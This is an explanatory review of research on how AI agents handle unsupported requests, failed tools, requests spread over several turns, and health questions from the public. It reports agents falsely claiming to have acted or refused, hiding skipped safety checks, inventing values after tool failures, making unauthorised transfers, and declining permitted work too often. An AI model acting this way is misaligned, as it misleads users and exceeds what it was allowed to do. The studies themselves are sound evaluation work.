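Larson and colleagues worry more about unsupported requests the assistant fails to recognize than about supported ones it refuses by mistake. In the first case the user gets a completely wrong response, whereas after a mistaken refusal they can try again or learn what the assistant does support. This priority seems right for a reminder, where trying again takes a few seconds and a false "Done" means a missed call. It is less convincing if refusals are so frequent that people stop asking for things the assistant can do.

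### How often newer models decline, ask or invent

A language model with tools usually has no confidence threshold, so if none of its tools fits a request, it has to generate a refusal. Ahmed and colleagues found that chatty or disordered wording can make a refusal less likely.

*When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) separates four things a model can do with a request: call a tool, ask for a missing detail, say it can't answer, or answer directly. All the questions need a tool, so any direct answer counts as invented. The unanswerable questions are deliberately close to what the tools could do. For instance, a model with access to student records might get a question about students' grades.

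GPT-4o chose the right kind of response 61% of the time. When it had no tools, it still produced a tool call in 26% of cases, although the sample included only 18 such questions. The Qwen models in the test often answered directly or asked for more information when they should have said they couldn't answer.

Models have improved since then, though unevenly. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on paired tasks. In one version of each task, the agent has everything it needs, and in the other, a single change means it should refuse or ask. The agent gets credit only if it handles both versions correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

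Each pair of tasks had a possible version and an impossible one. When the change between them left the agent without an adequate tool, the models handled 67% of pairs correctly on average, ranging from 38% for GPT-4o to 97% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some of the failures were on the possible version. Among pairs where the model completed the possible version, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 always held back on the impossible one, while GPT-5.5 did so 78% of the time and GPT-5.1 46%. Each figure is based on fewer than 40 pairs, and each model attempted each task once.

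A missing tool was the easiest of the eight situations in the test, which also included ambiguous instructions and conflicting evidence. Across all eight, agents properly refused or asked in 60% of the runs where they should have. In 20% they went ahead anyway, and in another 18% they held back without clearly telling the user, who might reasonably assume the job was done.

In the remaining 2.6%, the agent acted and then claimed to have refused. This is the opposite of pretending to have acted, and it can be worse, because the user doesn't know there is anything to undo. Agents sometimes went ahead even after noticing a problem. For example, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 made unauthorised $500 transfers after acknowledging that the tool for verifying them was missing.

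The results are less comfortable when the missing ability is only part of a longer conversation. Kirmayr, Stappen and André (2026), in *CAR-bench*, built a simulated in-car assistant with 58 tools for things like navigation, climate and email. For 90 of the tasks, they took away something the agent needed. Sometimes this was a whole tool, but it could also be one setting of a tool or one piece of information that a tool normally returns. To pass, the agent had to admit the limit to a simulated user without breaking the assistant's rules or making a faulty tool call. Each model tried every task three times:

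| Model | Passed on a single try | Passed on all three tries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 74% | 60% |
| GPT-5.2 | 74% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59% | 48% |
| Qwen3 32B | 43% | 27% |
| GPT-4.1 | 39% | 31% |

GPT-5 failed all three tries on 18% of the tasks. On another 22% it passed only some of the tries, so a driver who is told one day that the system can't do something might get an invented answer to the same request the next day.

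The simulated user caused some of these failures. When the researchers ran GPT-5 five times on each of the 90 tasks, they found 8 tasks where it failed only because the simulated user made mistakes.

The models also failed in different ways. In about 40% of the GPT-4.1 failures that Kirmayr and colleagues analysed, the model falsely reported having done something it couldn't do. GPT-5 more often hid what it couldn't do, in about 70% of its failures. The assistant's rules require a weather check before it opens the sunroof, for example, but if the weather tool is missing, GPT-5 may open the sunroof without mentioning the check. Because the sunroof opens as requested, the driver has even less reason to suspect a problem than the person booking a table for a dog.

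A newer result on the same benchmark looks better. In *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 ran inside a program that checked its drafts before they reached the driver. It passed 90% of missing-ability tasks on a single try and 70% on all three tries. There were only ten such tasks, so each is worth ten percentage points, and the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the newer model and how much from the checking program.

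### Tools that return nothing useful

An agent may have the right tool and still be unable to answer because the tool fails. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, tested this on Gemini 2.5 Flash with 688 questions about fictional bank accounts, stock levels, flights and the like. The model had to call a tool, and the tool never returned a usable value. In 14.1% of replies, the model either gave a value without a warning or declined for a false reason ("I am not able to access account balances").

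Whether the model misled the user depended almost entirely on whether the tool reported its own failure. When the tool returned an error, the model never misled the user under the same instructions. When it returned "ok" with a bad value, the rate of misleading replies ranged from 3.5% for output that broke off early to 45.3% for a value replaced by "[REDACTED]". Some of these replies are less deceptive than others, since Sethi and colleagues also count a reply that simply passes on the garbled value. A user told that their balance is "#Zx!!" will know something is wrong, unlike one given a plausible figure such as $4,182.30.

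Developers can control much of this. The researchers found no instructions for handling tool failures in nine widely used frameworks for building agents. When they added one sentence that made the model state whether retrieval was "OK" or "FAILED" before answering, the rate fell from 14.1% to 0.87%.

Models can also invent an answer instead of using a working tool. In *Why Didn't It Check?* (2026), Qwen3 32B made unsupported claims in 33 of 512 replies, even though its instructions forbade guessing and a single tool call would have provided the answer. Gemma 4 called the tool every time and made no unsupported claims.

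### Models that decline too much

Training a model to decline can have the same drawback as a strict threshold. When Ross and colleagues added examples of declining and asking to the training data of a small model, its accuracy on their test rose from 48% to 68%. But its score on a separate test of correct tool calls fell from 58% to 52%, because it now used tools too rarely. Showing the model a good and a bad response to the same request worked better. In a slightly larger model, this method raised accuracy from 49% to 70% without lowering the tool-call score.

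Even without such training, an available tool can stop a model from answering. *When Tools Get in the Way* (2026) tested models on questions they could answer from their own knowledge, with and without a related but unnecessary tool. With the tool available, the models no longer gave 1,056 of the answers they had given without it. Adding one sentence about what the tool was for raised the share of questions answered by up to 45.6 percentage points, but the models then sometimes failed to use the tool when they needed it.

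## What happens when a request arrives in pieces or changes along the way?

People often leave something out of their first message. For example, someone might ask for a reminder, add the time later, and then change the time because of choir practice. An agent that handles a complete request well may do much worse when it gets the same details over several turns.

In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) measured how models cope when a request arrives in pieces. They took requests that models could already handle and gave them to the models one piece at a time. Most later work on the problem builds on their method.

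### How a sharded conversation works

The researchers call the pieces shards, and they call a conversation that delivers them one by one a sharded conversation. In one of their examples, a school maths problem, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the task is to work out how long he will take to have 60. Eight melt each hour, so Jay gains 12 an hour and needs 5 hours.

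The sharded version has five pieces:

1. How long until Jay is ready for the snowball fight?
2. The fight is with his sister.
3. He makes 20 snowballs an hour.
4. He wants 60.
5. Two melt every 15 minutes.

A model that answers after the fourth piece will divide 60 by 20 and get 3 hours, which is correct given the information so far. When the fifth piece arrives, the model has to abandon an answer it has already written out and explained.

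To make the pieces, a language model splits each request and rewords the parts so that they sound like conversation. The first piece always gives the overall goal, and the others should make sense in any order. The researchers then test a model on all the pieces together, both in order and shuffled, and discard the request if the model's score on either version is below 80% of its score on the original. Finally, they review the remaining requests by hand.

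Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, plays the user. It has all the pieces but reveals at most one per turn, choosing whichever best fits the conversation. If the agent asks how many snowballs Jay wants, for example, the user should reveal that next. The agent isn't told that the request is incomplete, and it can ask a question, discuss the problem or answer straight away. The conversation ends when the agent gives a correct answer or the user has nothing left to reveal. The agent is scored on its best answer, and it can have several attempts in a sharded conversation but only one when it receives the whole request at once.

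Rewording the request could lower scores even if splitting it did no harm, so the researchers ran a control called CONCAT, which lists all the reworded pieces in a single message. On average, models scored 95% as well on this list as on the original request. Rewording therefore explains little of the loss in sharded conversations, and the rest must come from spreading the pieces over several turns.

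### Lower scores and less consistent results

Laban and colleagues tested 15 models, from the small Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, on six tasks with about 100 requests each. They ran every request ten times in each format, for a total of more than 200,000 conversations. Every model did worse on every task when the request arrived in pieces, and the average drop was 39% of the original score. These are the scores for GPT-4.1, whose overall drop was close to the average:

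| Task | Original request | All pieces in one message | One piece per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Tool calls | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| School maths | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Table captions | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Summaries of documents | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

Running each request ten times also let the researchers separate two kinds of loss. Aptitude is a model's 90th-percentile score on a request, roughly how well it does in its best runs. Unreliability is the gap between its 90th-percentile and 10th-percentile scores, roughly the difference between its best and worst runs.

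Suppose a model averages 60% on ten problems. If it solves the same six every time and never solves the other four, its aptitude is 60% and its unreliability is zero. If it solves each of nine problems in six or seven runs out of ten and never solves the other one, its aptitude is 90% and its unreliability is 90 points.

In sharded conversations, where a request arrives in pieces, the models' aptitude fell by 16% on average and their unreliability rose by 112%. The gap between good and bad runs of the same request averaged 50 points. Laban and colleagues conclude that the models mainly became less reliable and lost relatively little ability.

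This depends heavily on the definition of aptitude. Four of the six tasks mark each answer as right or wrong, and there a model that solves a problem in three runs out of ten gets the same aptitude score as one that solves it every time. A user who asks only once would notice the difference. High aptitude here means that the model can still succeed sometimes, so it is worth starting again after a failure.

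Splitting a request into just two pieces can make a model less consistent. In a smaller experiment, the researchers split each of 31 requests into two to eight pieces. For GPT-4o, the gap between good and bad runs was 19 points with the whole request, 49 with two pieces and 71 with eight. These requests were unusually complex, so the result may not apply to "Remind me to call Mum" followed by "at six". Laban and colleagues expect the worst losses on tasks with at least three pieces in which each new piece changes the whole answer.

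### Four possible causes

Laban and colleagues looked through the conversations for behaviour that might explain the failures, and they suggest four causes.

In the Python and maths conversations, models averaged 31% when they first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64% when they waited until the last fifth. This comparison may exaggerate the effect of answering too early, because a correct answer ends the conversation. If the researchers measured "early" and "late" against the conversation's actual length, a correct first answer would always count as late.

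Models tended to build on their earlier, mistaken answers instead of starting afresh, so the answers grew longer with each attempt. Even the correct Python programs were 27% longer than those the models wrote when they had the whole request at once.

In the summary task, the model received new documents at each turn and updated its summary, but it neglected documents from the middle of the conversation. By the eighth turn, 20% of its citations were to documents from the latest turn and 13% to documents from the first, but only 8% each to those from the second and third.

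Among runs of the same model on the same request, those with the shortest replies averaged 41% and those with the longest averaged 36%, although tool calls didn't follow this pattern. Long replies may contain more unsupported assumptions, which the model later confuses with what the user asked for. But a conversation that is already going badly may also lead to longer replies.

More reasoning before each reply did not solve the problem. The performance of the study's two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, dropped about as much as that of the other models, and their replies were a third longer on average than the others'.

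### Repeating what the user has said

If models lose track of details, reminding them should help. Laban and colleagues tried two ways of doing this. In SNOWBALL, each user message repeats all the earlier pieces and adds a new one. In RECAP, the conversation runs as usual, and then one last message tells the model that its earlier answers were wrong and lists every piece again. These are the average scores on four tasks:

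| Format | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original request | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All pieces in one message (CONCAT) | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| SNOWBALL | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| RECAP | 66.5 | 76.6 |

RECAP recovered about half of the loss, but it isn't realistic because an agent talking to a real person doesn't know which message will be the last. SNOWBALL avoids that problem, but it recovered only about a third of the loss for GPT-4o-mini and a fifth for GPT-4o.

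The last RECAP message contains all the same details as CONCAT, yet GPT-4o scored 14 points lower with RECAP. The main difference is the conversation before that message, so something in it still lowers the score even after the user has restated the whole request.

Two simpler remedies did little. Telling GPT-4o that the user might leave things out, and that it could ask questions, raised its average by about one point. Minimizing the randomness in the models' word choices still left a gap of about 30 points between good and bad runs, because a small difference in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation. Laban and colleagues advise users whose conversation has gone wrong to start a new chat with all their requirements in one message, and the CONCAT scores suggest that this is good advice.

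### Do newer models still get lost?

Laban's team later repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward. The average drop shrank from 39% to 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* (February 2026). The drop shrank most on Python tasks, where some models lost only 10% to 20%.

More recent results show the same uneven progress. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, adapted 414 of the original requests and tested eight models in September. Splitting the requests lowered average accuracy from 92% to 55%. These are the results for two of the newest models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5:

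| Task | Luna, whole request | Luna, in pieces | Sonnet 5, whole request | Sonnet 5, in pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 96% | 93% | 97% | 88% |
| School maths | 95% | 77% | 95% | 65% |
| Database queries | 94% | 43% | 94% | 42% |
| Tool calls | 87% | 41% | 95% | 51% |

The problem has nearly disappeared for Luna on short Python functions, perhaps because developers now train models on long coding conversations. The database results are harder to interpret because seven of the eight models scored between 36% and 43% on split requests, although they differ greatly in size and strength. This suggests that something in the test conversations or the scoring limits the scores of all seven.

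The average loss depends a good deal on which tasks are included. Li, Fu and colleagues (2027), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested Luna on all six of the original tasks and found an average loss of 13.7 points, less than half its loss on the four tasks above. The six include captions and summaries, where scores start low and have less room to fall. In the same test, Grok 4.5 lost 16.4 points and the much older GPT-4o lost 19.3, so newer models seem to lose somewhat less.

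Splitting a question across messages causes an extra problem when the agent has to search for the answer, because a message like "it came out the year after that film" is a poor search query on its own. Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, simulated 1.5 million conversations in which an agent looked up documents before each reply. Splitting the questions lowered answer quality by 11.7% on average when the agent searched with everything the user had said, and by 16.3% when it searched with only the latest message.

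With some search methods, much of this loss came from the rewording alone, because different phrasing retrieved different documents. The reassuring CONCAT result therefore doesn't apply to every kind of agent. Repeating the earlier messages nearly eliminated the gap for some search methods, but never did so in the original study.

A conversation may also contain several complete requests that build on one another. In *ToolTurns* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded on 74.7% of opening requests and 68.6% of second follow-ups. But the automatic judge could not see the results of earlier tool calls, so it may have wrongly penalised replies that reused them. *ToolTurns* therefore doesn't treat the difference as a reliable measure of how conversation length affects performance.

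### When the user changes the request

A sharded conversation only adds information, and nothing the user says early on turns out to be wrong. Real users also correct themselves and move on to other things. Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, simulated three kinds of change, which they illustrate with a search for a restaurant in New York:

- **Reveal:** the user adds a detail, such as being vegan.
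- **Revise:** the user replaces a detail, so that New York becomes Brooklyn.
- **Switch:** the user moves to a related task, such as booking a table, and some of the earlier details still apply.

The researchers build each conversation from a test problem with a known answer. They hold back some of its details to reveal later, invent wrong values for the user to correct, and invent a related task for the user to ask about first. By the last turn, the user's request matches the original problem, so the researchers can still use the original answer for grading.

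In the main test, each kind of change happened twice, for up to seven turns in all. These are the success rates on the original problem and at the end of the changing conversation:

| Model | School maths | Database queries | Document research | Software repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 99.0% → 80.5% | 80% → 71% | 65% → 57% | 86% → 80% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.0% → 82.0% | 75% → 72% | 51% → 40% | 86% → 84% |
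| Kimi K2.6 | 96.5% → 79.5% | 75% → 68% | 55% → 52% | 86% → 72% |
| GPT 5.1 | 98.0% → 82.0% | 72% → 66% | 49% → 34% | 72% → 0% |

GPT 5.5 went from almost never missing a school maths problem to missing one in five. Its 6-point drop on software repair is less certain because it represents only three of 50 problems.

GPT 5.1 scored zero on software repair, but it tended to run out of tool calls before it finished, so the score doesn't show that it had lost the ability to fix software. Fewer than 4 in 100 of its calls ran or edited code, and the rest searched or read files. Grok 4.20 and Mistral Large 3 also scored zero. The limit was usually 100 calls per turn, but Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V3.2 were allowed 200 because they ran out more easily. With that limit, DeepSeek showed no loss. An agent that never finishes isn't useful, but these zeros are better evidence of how models use a limited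 number of calls than of whether they understood the user.

Tack and colleagues also tested each kind of change separately. On school maths, GPT 5.5 scored 96% with reveals, 97% with revisions and 87.5% with switches. They conclude that switching is consistently the hardest, but on document research, reveals lowered GPT 5.5's score from 65% to 46%, while switches lowered it only to 62%.

The loss from reveals on maths was also small compared with the sharded results, where even Luna lost 18 points. Tack's test had only two reveals, so each message could contain several details, while a sharded conversation adds one detail at a time. Losses on simple problems may therefore be small when people give their details in a few messages with several details each.

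Sometimes a user suggests a change and then decides against it. A person might say "Should I make it seven instead? No, leave it at six", and the reminder should stay at six. Chen and colleagues tested this by adding a proposed change to a sharded conversation and having the user either accept or reject it. Compared with an ordinary sharded conversation, average accuracy fell by 5.6 points when the user accepted the change and by 8.1 points when the user rejected it, even though a rejected change leaves the task as it was.

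In about 60% of the new errors after a rejection, the model's answer contained the rejected detail. The models seem to have treated a detail the user had merely mentioned as one the user wanted. This happened in single messages too, where adding a rejected proposal to a complete request lowered accuracy from 92% to 84%.

The effect also built up over the conversation. In four models, four rejected proposals in a row lowered accuracy by 21 points. Even two harmless questions about existing details lowered average accuracy by 4.4 points. Some proposals are odd, such as suggesting a new name for a Python function and asking whether the model recommends it, so the exact figures may not carry over to ordinary conversation.

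### Competing explanations

Li and colleagues tested whether models' own earlier replies mislead them. They took completed conversations in which the request had been split across several messages, and replaced every reply except the last with the word "Acknowledged". They left the user's messages unchanged and had the model write its final answer again. The average score rose from 55.0% to 57.7%. Splitting the requests had lowered these models' scores by about 19 points on average, so replacing the replies recovered only about a seventh of the loss.

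That small average combines large gains and large losses. Scores on tool calls rose by 22 points, while scores on Python fell by 13, probably because the models lost useful drafts along with the bad ones. Among tasks with right or wrong answers, the edit turned 51% of failures into successes and 15% of successes into failures.

Some of these reversals may be due to chance. To check this, Li and colleagues had Qwen3-14B redo its final answer in 40 conversations, with and without the edit. It did much better with the edit, so chance can't explain the whole effect.

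They also tried replacing one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. In 64% of these, at least one replacement improved the result. That figure is less impressive given that they tried about six replacements per conversation and most made no difference, but it suggests that a few bad replies cause much of the problem. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) similarly found that models in real conversations often responded about as well without seeing their earlier replies, and that removing those replies restored some of the lost performance on multi-turn maths.

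Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, attribute the problem to a mismatch between what users mean and what models infer. They consider an early guess a sensible response to an incomplete request, because developers train models to be helpful and users don't want endless questions. But the model guesses what a typical user would want and then misreads the next message. If it answers "3 hours" and the user adds another detail without objecting, it may assume the user has accepted the answer.

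In the sharded tests, which split a request across several messages, GPT-5.2's score fell from over 90% to 48.5%. It rose to 72.6% when a second model first rewrote the conversation as one complete request. A memory tool that stored facts from the conversation raised GPT-4o-mini's score by only 3 points. This suggests that models usually have the details but fail to work out how they fit together.

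Liu and colleagues go too far when they argue that larger or better-trained models cannot solve the problem because the user has left out necessary information. Information is missing at the start of a sharded conversation, but the user has supplied all of it by the end, and the same models do well when they get the same pieces in a list. The improvement in Python also shows that newer models can overcome at least part of the problem.

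The two explanations are compatible, since a model can misjudge what the user wants, write an answer based on that guess, and then treat the answer as settled. Which explanation matters more probably depends on the task. When Tack and colleagues asked GPT 5.1 to state what the user currently wanted, it was right at least 96% of the time after reveals and revisions, but only 82% of the time after two switches. Misunderstanding the user therefore explains much of the trouble with switches. It explains the RECAP result less well, because GPT-4o still fell short after the user had restated the whole request.

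### Are the losses an artefact of artificial users?

The simulated user in a sharded conversation releases one small detail at a time, even though it has all the information from the start, and it rarely corrects a wrong assumption. A real person who read that Jay needed 3 hours might say "No, you've forgotten that some of them melt", which would be a much clearer sign to the model that its answer is wrong. Liu and colleagues call such simulated users "lazy" for this reason.

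Laban and colleagues accept that their simulated conversations aren't natural, but they think the losses in real ones are probably larger. Their simulated user states its goal in the first message, never misunderstands a reply, never gives up, and eventually supplies every necessary detail, which real people may not do. Laban and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people had to convey a complete instruction through a chat interface and included all of it only 34% of the time. Their own scoring also favours sharded conversations by counting the best of several answers.

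According to The Decoder, Laban has also suggested that scores would drop more steeply when users change their minds. Later evidence is mixed. Rejected proposals lowered scores further in Chen and colleagues' tests, but simple corrections lowered GPT 5.5's score on school maths by only two points.

Real users make some things harder for the agent and others easier, and none of these studies compares the same tasks with real and simulated users, so it is unclear whether losses with real users are larger or smaller than 33% or 39%. The basic finding is more secure, because many models from several developers do worse when they get the same information over several turns. All the tasks had fairly definite goals, so the results may not apply to someone who chats for fun or makes up a story with an agent over many turns.

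## Why do people get worse answers from a model than it gives when tested alone?

Tests with simulated users don't show how real people would fare, but researchers have measured this directly for medical questions. Health is also a common reason to use a chatbot. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a poll in which 32% of US adults said they had used one for health information in the past year.

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave the same medical scenarios to language models alone, to people using those models, and to people using whatever they normally would at home. The models did far better alone than when people used them, and the people using them did no better than the people using their usual methods.

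### How the trial worked

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about conditions such as gallstones, pneumonia and the common cold. In one, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. The scenarios included irrelevant details about the patient's life, so participants had to work out what mattered. The three doctors agreed on the right next step for each scenario, on a five-point scale from looking after yourself at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the agreed answers, listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

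The 1,298 participants were UK adults who took part between August and October 2024. The researchers randomly assigned them to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (which searches the internet before replying) or a control group. The control group could use any source, and most of them chose a search engine or went straight to a trusted site such as the NHS website. Each participant worked through up to two scenarios, which gave 600 answers per group.

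Participants chose a next step and named all the conditions they thought relevant. If any one of those conditions was on the doctors' list, the answer counted as correct. The researchers also gave the full scenarios to the models with no person involved:

| Model | Named a relevant condition when alone | Chose the right next step when alone | Mentioned a relevant condition to a participant |
|---|---|---|---|
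| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 64.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 48.8% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 55.5% | 73.2% |

The first column averages 94.9% across the three models. Participants using the models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time, whichever model they had. The control group did significantly better, with odds of naming one 1.76 times as high, or roughly 45% of answers. The paper's abstract describes the chatbot users as "no better than the control group", but on this measure they did worse.

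The groups did not differ significantly on the next step. Chatbot users were right about 43% of the time, and people in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was. The models had less of an advantage here, since they averaged only 56.3% alone. Llama 3 did not do significantly better alone than with users.

### Where the information went missing

The table shows that the loss happened at two stages. The models named a relevant condition in 95% of cases when they had the whole scenario, but mentioned one in only about 69% of conversations, a drop of 26 points. The rate fell by at least another 34 points between the model's replies and the participants' final answers. At most about half of the people whose model mentioned a relevant condition named one themselves.

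To find out why, Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16, the user's first message left out information that the model needed. One person with the gallstones scenario didn't tell Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. In 7 of the 16, the user mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes in reply to a question from the model. This resembles a sharded conversation, except that some of the information never reaches the model.

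*What's Up, Doc?* (Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues, 2025) also found incomplete context in a collection of 11,000 real health conversations with chatbots, so the omissions aren't just a product of the experiment.

The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, the model first made a correct suggestion but added wrong ones when the user supplied more detail. In two others, it focused on a single incidental term, such as "Saudi Arabia". In another case, a model gave a participant in the UK part of an American phone number and the Australian emergency number in the same conversation.

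The second and larger loss came when participants had to choose among the model's suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were on the doctors' list. Of the conditions participants finally named, 38.7% were on the list, so they chose only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. Someone without medical training has no obvious way to tell which of two plausible conditions fits. Some participants seem to have relied on the model's tone, and one explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

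The scoring may account for part of this second loss. An answer needed only one match to score, so a model that listed five possibilities had a better chance than a person who named one, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. But the same rule applied to the control group, so the scoring is less likely to explain that group's better results.

### Two similar messages, opposite advice

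Two participants were given the same scenario, a subarachnoid haemorrhage, which is a life-threatening bleed around the brain. Both told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o told one that it might be a migraine or tension headache and suggested resting in a dark, quiet room, but told the other to go to the emergency room.

Only the second person had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly. "Very, very small words make very big differences," Bean told The New York Times (*Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*, 2026).

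The word "suddenly" matters here because sudden onset is the classic warning sign of such a bleed. The two messages therefore differed in meaning, and a doctor would also have treated them differently. But a severe headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light can also mean meningitis, so the first person needed urgent help too. GPT-4o offered reassurance without asking how the headache began, which a doctor would have asked. Each message also got only one reply, and these models can answer the same message differently on different runs, so the word "suddenly" may not explain the whole difference.

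### Why exam questions and simulated patients missed the problem

Developers usually test a model's medical knowledge with exam questions. MedQA is a collection of questions based on medical licensing exams, and Bean and colleagues selected 236 of them about the conditions in their scenarios. The models mostly beat the 60% pass mark. Yet in several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions for a scenario, while people who used it for that scenario scored below 20%.

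Exam scores also poorly predicted which scenarios people would find hard. Some comparisons used very few questions (six for tinnitus), so a modest relationship could have gone unnoticed.

An exam question sets out the relevant findings, which a patient would otherwise have to describe, and offers a short list of answers. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls this the preformulation gap, because the test begins after somebody has put the problem into words. An exam also ends once the model has answered, so it misses the larger of the two losses in the trial, which occurred when people received a relevant suggestion and didn't use it.

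Bean and colleagues had GPT-4o play the patient in 300 conversations, with instructions to use everyday language and to behave as if it had no medical knowledge. These simulated patients did much better than the real participants, naming a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and choosing the right next step 57.3% of the time.

The test with simulated patients did not show developers where the problems were, because it was not too easy by a constant amount. Across scenarios, how often simulated patients named a relevant condition was unrelated to how often people did, and how often they chose the right next step was only weakly related. The simulated patients also behaved too much alike. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right next step or none did.

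A model told that it has no medical knowledge probably still uses information from its training about which symptoms matter. It may mention the sudden onset of a headache because doctors care about it, whereas a person may leave it out.

### When users suggest the answer

Several participants mainly asked closed questions, such as "Could this be related to stress?" These questions narrow the topics the model is likely to cover, and its answer may simply confirm the participant's suggestion.

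Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, tested how 17 models respond to a series of suggestions. They used questions from two medical exam collections and a set of real cases from the JAMA medical journals. The model saw the whole case at the start, but the possible answers came in stages. It first chose between the right answer and a wrong one. In each later turn, the researchers offered another wrong answer and asked the model to stick or switch. If it ever chose a wrong answer, it failed the question.

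In a second version, the researchers removed the right answer, so that the model had to keep choosing "none of the above". These are some of the results on the JAMA cases:

| Model | All answers at once | Answers in stages | In stages, with no right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 78.5% | 76.2% | 49.0% |
| GPT-4o | 69.2% | 52.5% | 19.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 61.3% | 60.2% | 19.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67.2% | 37.8% | 25.8% |

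GPT-5.2 hardly ever abandoned a right answer, losing at most 2.5 points on any of the three question sets. It was much worse at rejecting suggestions when all of them were wrong. Guo and colleagues report a loss of 21 to 35 points there, but their starting scores are identical to the models' scores on the ordinary questions, so the figure seems to compare two different tasks. The final score is easier to interpret. By that measure, GPT-5.2 accepted a wrong diagnosis in about half of these cases.

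Another test measured whether models can tell a good suggestion from a bad one. After rejecting one wrong answer on a JAMA case, GPT-5.2 accepted the right answer 93% of the time and another wrong answer 20% of the time. For GPT-4o, the figures were 94% and 53%. A worried patient who keeps suggesting explanations to a model like GPT-4o will probably soon get it to agree with a wrong one.

The models had to answer without reasoning first, so they may look more suggestible than they are in ordinary use. The averages for all 17 models are also doubtful because they include three Qwen 3 models that accepted right and wrong suggestions equally often, a little under half the time, and ended with about 6% on MedQA. That looks more like random answering than persuasion, and it pulls the averages down.

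Other people's opinions can have a similar effect. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* describes a test by Ramaswamy and colleagues of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service. When a message mentioned that family or friends had played down the symptoms, the advice in borderline cases shifted, mostly towards less urgent care.

### Is the user at fault, or the model?

The models had the medical knowledge, but patients can't be expected to know which symptoms matter. Bean and colleagues point out that doctors interview patients for this reason. A model that answers the public has to do the same, and it has to give advice that is easy to act on.

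Current models can fail even when they ask a clarifying question. In an example from *CARE-Bench*, a user writes only "I feel dizzy". The right response is a single well-chosen question, but the model puts the question at the end of its reply, where a dizzy person could easily miss it.

People don't seem to mind answering a model's questions. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), Sayres, Hao and colleagues had 130 people discuss their own health concerns with Gemini 2.5 Flash and with a version that Google had trained to ask for missing details. Participants rated the second version as more helpful and better tailored to their situation. The study measured only their opinions, so it doesn't show whether they got more accurate answers.

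Medical training may also help people use a model. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial with 68 students, those with a model got 77.5% of diagnoses right, compared with 32.4% for those without one. The students probably knew which findings to give the model and could judge its suggestions. The cases also differed from those given to Bean's participants, so the comparison is only suggestive.

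The gap between models alone and models with users also appears outside medicine. In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) turned 396 multiple-choice questions on maths, physics and moral judgement into conversations between people and either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. When a model tested alone replied with a single letter, as is usual, its score differed from that of people using it by 21 points on average. Letting the model answer in its own words reduced the difference to 10 points.

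GPT-4o beat the weaker model by 25 points when the models were tested alone, but people using GPT-4o beat people using the weaker one by less than 10. Users left out parts of the question, which hurt the stronger model's results, but they also caught some of the weaker model's mistakes.

People did better at maths with GPT-4o than on their own. The medical trial may have found no such benefit because its comparison group had more help. Bean's control group could read the NHS website, while people who worked alone in the maths study were meant to rely on their own knowledge. A chatbot may be much better than no help but no better than a good web page.

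### Would real patients and newer models do better?

Bean's participants received £2.25 to imagine that they were ill. Real patients can feel where the pain is and have more reason to persist, but they may also be too frightened to describe it clearly. Acting may therefore have widened the gap between people using a model and the model tested alone. It is harder to see why acting would make chatbot users do worse than a control group that was also acting.

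The three models are also old now. Newer ones have more medical knowledge, but that alone wouldn't prevent the loss that occurred after a model had mentioned a relevant condition. A model that asked better questions and made clear which explanation was most likely might help more.

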